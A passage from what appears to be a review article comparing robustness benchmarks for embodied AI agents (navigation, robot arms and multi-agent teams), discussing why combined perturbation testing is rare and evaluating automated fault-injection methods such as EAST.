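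| Test | Sensor | Instruction | Action | Physics | Runtime change | Partner | Opponent | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNav (2021) | yes | – | yes | partly | – | – | – | – |
| *NavTrust* (2026) | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Knocked Off Course* (2026) | – | – | yes | partly | yes | – | – | – |
| *MECoBench* (2026) | – | partly | – | – | – | – | – | partly |
| *Habitat 3.0* (2023) | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
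| *PARTNR* (2024) | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | yes | – | yes | yes | – | partly | partly | – |
| *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes |
| *Adversarial Policies* (2019) | – | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| *EAST* (2026) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |

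Every column has a full "yes" from at least one test outside manipulation, but most of those tests cover only one or two kinds of disturbance, and none combines altered instructions with faults in movement. The three arm tests in the last rows cover more of the first five columns but none of the last three, except that *Robust Gymnasium* includes a second arm that gets in the way.

Arm tests are also more thorough. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* ran 17 policies under 42 perturbations, for a total of 714 combinations. Jiang and colleagues tested seven navigation agents, but depth faults apply to only four of them and instruction faults to only three, so their test has 86 combinations.

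However, six of the twelve tests date from 2026, and four of those concern navigation or teams. Navigation also had a broad test earlier than the table shows. In 2022, Rajic tested two agents under 42 configurations of image and movement faults, equal to the number of perturbations in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

Surveys mostly describe the gap rather than measure it. In 2025, Feng and colleagues wrote that most research on embodied AI had focused on single agents, often in static and closed environments, and that benchmarks for embodied teams had only recently begun to appear. Their judgement about the field predates the tests from 2026. In *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) review benchmarks available up to May 2026. They group the benchmarks by how researchers build and maintain them, not by what the benchmarks perturb, and don't claim to cover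 every paper.

### Missing features and deliberate omissions

Some gaps come from simulators. Because RoboTHOR lacked zones of different friction, a robot in RobustNav never crosses from dry tiles to wet ones.

Other gaps are deliberate. Jiang and colleagues left motor faults to future work so that *NavTrust* would not depend on a particular simulator and others could reproduce it. They include vibration and wheel slip only through their effect on the image, such as motion blur. This choice is practical, because a program can blur images from any simulator, while simulating wheel slip requires changing the code that moves the robot. But it means their robots always move exactly as commanded. *Knocked Off Course* later showed how much harm a worn wheel can do even when the images are sharp.

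*LIBERO-Pro2.0* likewise doesn't vary mass, inertia, friction, stiffness or damping, although LIBERO runs on MuJoCo, which can simulate all of them. When an arm "drops" an object in this benchmark, the program places the object within the arm's reach instead of simulating the fall. This guarantees that the arm can still complete the task, but it excludes cases such as a mug rolling off the table.

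Missing simulator features therefore explain only a small part of the lack of testing. Friction was deliberately left out of the largest arm benchmark, and Tian and colleagues varied it in another simulator.

### Too many combinations

The 42 perturbation types in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* form 861 pairs and 11,480 triples. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested ten pairs and ten triples on five policies. At 240 attempts per pair, testing every pair would take 206,640 attempts for each policy. The attempts that the researchers recorded while checking their tasks averaged about 15 seconds, so each policy would need roughly 860 hours of robot time. Some pairs would be pointless or impossible, but even a tenth of the pairs would be more than anyone has tested.

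The number of conditions to test also multiplies with the number of possible partners. With ten, as in the tidying test of *Habitat 3.0*, 861 pairs become 8,610 conditions, and there are even more if the partner can have faults too.

This helps explain why teams have so few tests, but not why navigation has fewer than manipulation, because the same arithmetic applies to both. Rajic's 17 image faults and 5 movement faults form 85 mixed pairs, and he tested 20 combinations of the two, a far larger share than the 10 out of 861 pairs tested for robot arms.

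### The cost of training and checking

The study of 3,060 cooperating teams took about 230,000 GPU hours, measured on a GTX 4090 graphics card. That is equivalent to 26 years on one card, or about 75 hours per team, including training and all 27 test conditions. Part of that time went to learned attacks, because four of the 13 disturbances that Li and colleagues used rely on an attacker that has to learn what harms a team. If each team had its own attackers, they would require 12,240 further training runs.

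*LIBERO-Pro2.0* needed no training for its main comparison because it used 17 policies their developers had already published. But most of the navigation agents in *NavTrust* were also available ready-trained, as are the language models that control household agents. The effort of training is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of tests only in the case of teams that learn by trial and error.

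We also can't say which field uses the most resources overall. Lai and colleagues found that most benchmark papers don't report comparable figures for money, working hours, robot time or GPU hours, so they compare resource use only qualitatively.

A lack of public training code makes it harder to fix an agent's weaknesses, but it is less of an obstacle to testing for them. Jiang and colleagues retrained only one of their seven agents, ETPNav, to cope with image and depth faults. Several of the others involve no training, and little public training code exists for the rest. The team could still measure how all seven failed, because testing requires only the finished agent.

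Checking altered tasks takes human time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* applies 42 perturbations to 40 tasks, and 1,648 of the 1,680 possible combinations proved valid. Reviewers went through all 1,648 in six rounds. In each round, the π₀.₅ policy attempted every altered task twice, and the reviewers watched the videos to check, for example, that a moved bowl was within reach, that a path around the obstacle existed and that the change occurred at the right moment. They reviewed 19,776 attempts in total, or more than 82 hours of video.

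One person can watch 82 hours of video in about two working weeks, which is manageable for a research group. The same procedure would be much harder for long household tasks. If each attempt lasted ten minutes, 19,776 attempts would fill about 3,300 hours. Researchers testing a team, unlike those testing a single arm, also have to ask whether the agents still have the information they need. When *AgentComm-Bench* cuts bandwidth to zero, its navigating agents have no targets, so their failure is weak evidence of how well they cope.

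Lai and colleagues conclude that automation often shifts this work from writing tasks and collecting data to validation, auditing and maintenance. In *PARTNR*, for example, people still had to check every test task that its language model wrote. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to produce some of its 39,390 training demonstrations, but its developers still reviewed the altered tasks themselves.

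### What team benchmarks leave out

Liu and colleagues compare ten benchmarks for cooperating agents, including their own, in a table. It lists how many test cases each benchmark has, whether its agents receive images, and whether they can explicitly send messages.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Images | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCoBench | 6 | no | yes |
| Collab-Overcooked | 30 | no | yes |
| COOP² | 36 | no | yes |
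| CoELA | 44 | no | yes |
| MineCollab | 184 | no | yes |
| *MECoBench* | 192 | yes | yes |
| VillagerBench | 225 | no | no |
| TeamCraft | 950 | yes | no |
| FurnMove | 1,000 | yes | no |
| *PARTNR* | 1,000 | no | no |

Seven of the ten benchmarks give their agents only text, so researchers can't use them to test the effect of a dirty camera lens. Four have no explicit messages, so researchers can't test late or garbled ones. Only *MECoBench* has both images and messages, so only there could a researcher test whether a dirty lens on one robot leads to false reports that mislead the others. Liu and colleagues chose the columns to show what sets their own benchmark apart, but the omissions are real, and they explain more of the missing tests than any simulator feature does.

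Small benchmark size is a weaker explanation. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the standard error is about 19 percentage points with 6 attempts, 7 with 44, and 1.4 with 1,000. Running each of RoCoBench's six cases once could therefore reveal only a very large drop in success. But researchers can get more precise estimates by repeating each case with different starting positions, as *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does with only eight tasks. Repetition can't show how an agent would do on other tasks, but this limit applies to robot arms as much as to teams of agents.

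Half of the ten benchmarks also fix the size of the team, so they can't test what happens when a robot leaves or joins. Research on connected cars has gone further by testing both degraded cameras and delayed messages, though mostly on recorded drives.

### A shared benchmark or more interest?

Manipulation has a benchmark that nearly everyone uses. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes LIBERO as the de facto standard for tabletop tasks, and at least four other robustness tests build on it: *LIBERO-PRO*, *LIBERO-Plus*, *LIBERO-MOR* and LIBERO-Para. Researchers can immediately try a new LIBERO perturbation on many published policies that handle the same tasks. The near-perfect scores on the unperturbed tasks are another reason to make the test harder.

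Navigation also has shared simulators and datasets, but its agents do different tasks. In *NavTrust*, three agents follow routes and four search for objects, so no single test ranks all seven. Their success rates without faults were often between 50% and 65%, so developers can still make progress without adding faults. A plausible guess is that this is why they add fewer. The ten team benchmarks vary even more, with different tasks, team sizes and forms of communication.

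Overcooked, a cartoon kitchen on a grid, has little direct commercial use, yet Zhang and colleagues counted hundreds of papers on it. A shared benchmark can evidently attract a lot of testing without much interest from robot makers. But nearly all of those papers changed the partners and not the kitchen, so other kinds of change were rarely tested. LIBERO may have narrowed testing in a similar way, since its tasks have one arm and no other agents.

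The main evidence that developers are more interested in manipulation is the number of models. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* could choose from at least 17 published arm policies, most of them from 2025 or 2026, and several from companies. This shows that many people are working on such policies, but not that they care more about robustness than people who build navigation agents, or that their interest came before the benchmark. Developer interest and a shared benchmark probably reinforce each other, because a popular field settles on a common test, which makes the field easier to join. Separating the two causes would require data on funding, developers' reasons, or what happened in each field before and after a shared benchmark appeared.

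### Generating tests automatically

If testing is rare partly because tests are hard to design and check, programs might do some of that work. Tian and colleagues automate some of it with fault injection, deliberately causing a fault to see how a system reacts. They inject the faults into a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a physical system, so that no real robot gets damaged. Their twin is RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots.

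The method starts from hazards that earlier research has reported, such as a robot dropping an object. It links each hazard to one or more of eight faults that a program can cause:

- hiding the target object from the camera
- leaving the target out of the instruction
- swapping two roles in the instruction
- moving or turning an object
- changing an object's friction
- overriding a command to the gripper
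- delaying the commands to one arm
- making one hand release an object before the other is ready to take it

The program then checks which faults apply to each task and policy. A handover fault, for example, needs a task with a handover. Six tasks, two policies and eight faults give 96 possible combinations, and 74 passed this check. The other 22 were excluded, as expected if only one task has a handover and one of the policies, ACT, takes no instruction that could be altered.

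For each remaining combination, the program chooses settings such as how far to move the object, discards duplicates, and finalizes the list of tests before running any. During each run, it checks that the fault took effect. After the run, it checks the recorded positions and events against safety rules, separately from whether the robot completed the task.

Tian and colleagues compared this method with three other ways of choosing tests. Each method had 600 tests, divided into five rounds. The coverage column gives the number of combinations with at least one valid test in each round.

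| How the tests were chosen | Valid tests | Combinations covered, out of 74 | Valid tests with a safety violation | Distinct failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EAST* | 515 | 63 | 35% | 27 |
| At random among permitted tests | 546 | 53–59 | 36% | 39 |
| First rule that applies | 600 | 12 | 41% | 8 |
| RoboTwin's own domain randomisation | 600 | – | 0% | 0 |

*EAST* covered the most combinations, but random choice among permitted tests found 39 distinct failures, compared with 27 for *EAST*. *EAST* is the better choice for a developer who must document that every fault was tried, but the random tests would have been better for finding as many different failures as possible. Choosing the first applicable rule gave the highest rate of violations but the narrowest coverage, so failure rate is a misleading measure of how good a test is.

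The zero safety violations under domain randomisation may not be evidence of safety, because a violation seems to count only when a test poses a defined safety challenge, and randomised lighting or textures pose none. All 459 runs in which the handover fault took effect ended in a safety violation, so that test measures what the program did to the robot more than how the policy responded.

The safety checks did find violations that success rates miss. In 82 of the 515 valid *EAST* runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule on the way. In one of these runs, the program changed the instruction from putting a container on a plate to putting the plate on the container. The robot released the container in the wrong place before eventually putting it on the plate, and the run counted as a success with a violation. Under the rules of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, this would not be a fair test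 of robustness, because the new instruction specifies a different result. An automatic check can confirm that a fault occurred, but a person may still have to decide what a good response would be.

The automatic checks save effort. They raised the share of attempted tests that were valid by 16.5 percentage points over unrestricted random generation. But two experts still had to review how the method links hazards to faults.

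So far, this approach has mostly added tests in manipulation, where many already existed. All six tasks involve arms, each test has only one fault, and none of the eight faults changes a partner, an opponent or a message between agents. The handover is between two hands of the same robot. The experiments used no physical robots.

Extending the method to messages looks straightforward. A program could delay, delete or falsify a message much as it delays a command to an arm, and the check for whether a fault applies would exclude teams that don't communicate. Adding new partners is harder, because each partner is a policy that someone has to train or write, and no range of settings describes all the partners a robot might meet. The safety rules would also have to assign responsibility when two robots collide.

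Other automatic methods avoid some of these limits. *EAST* fixes its list in advance, so it can't follow up a promising failure, whereas MADRID's search builds on the worst situations it has already found. Tian and colleagues also describe DriveFuzz, which repeatedly alters traffic scenes in a driving simulator and checks whether the car does something dangerous. Metamorphic testing, which researchers have already applied to vision-language-action policies, compares related runs when nobody can specify the correct behaviour. For example, if a tester mirrors a room left to right, a navigation agent's success rate should stay about the same. Such a test doesn't need a person to judge the best route, which makes it attractive for long household tasks.
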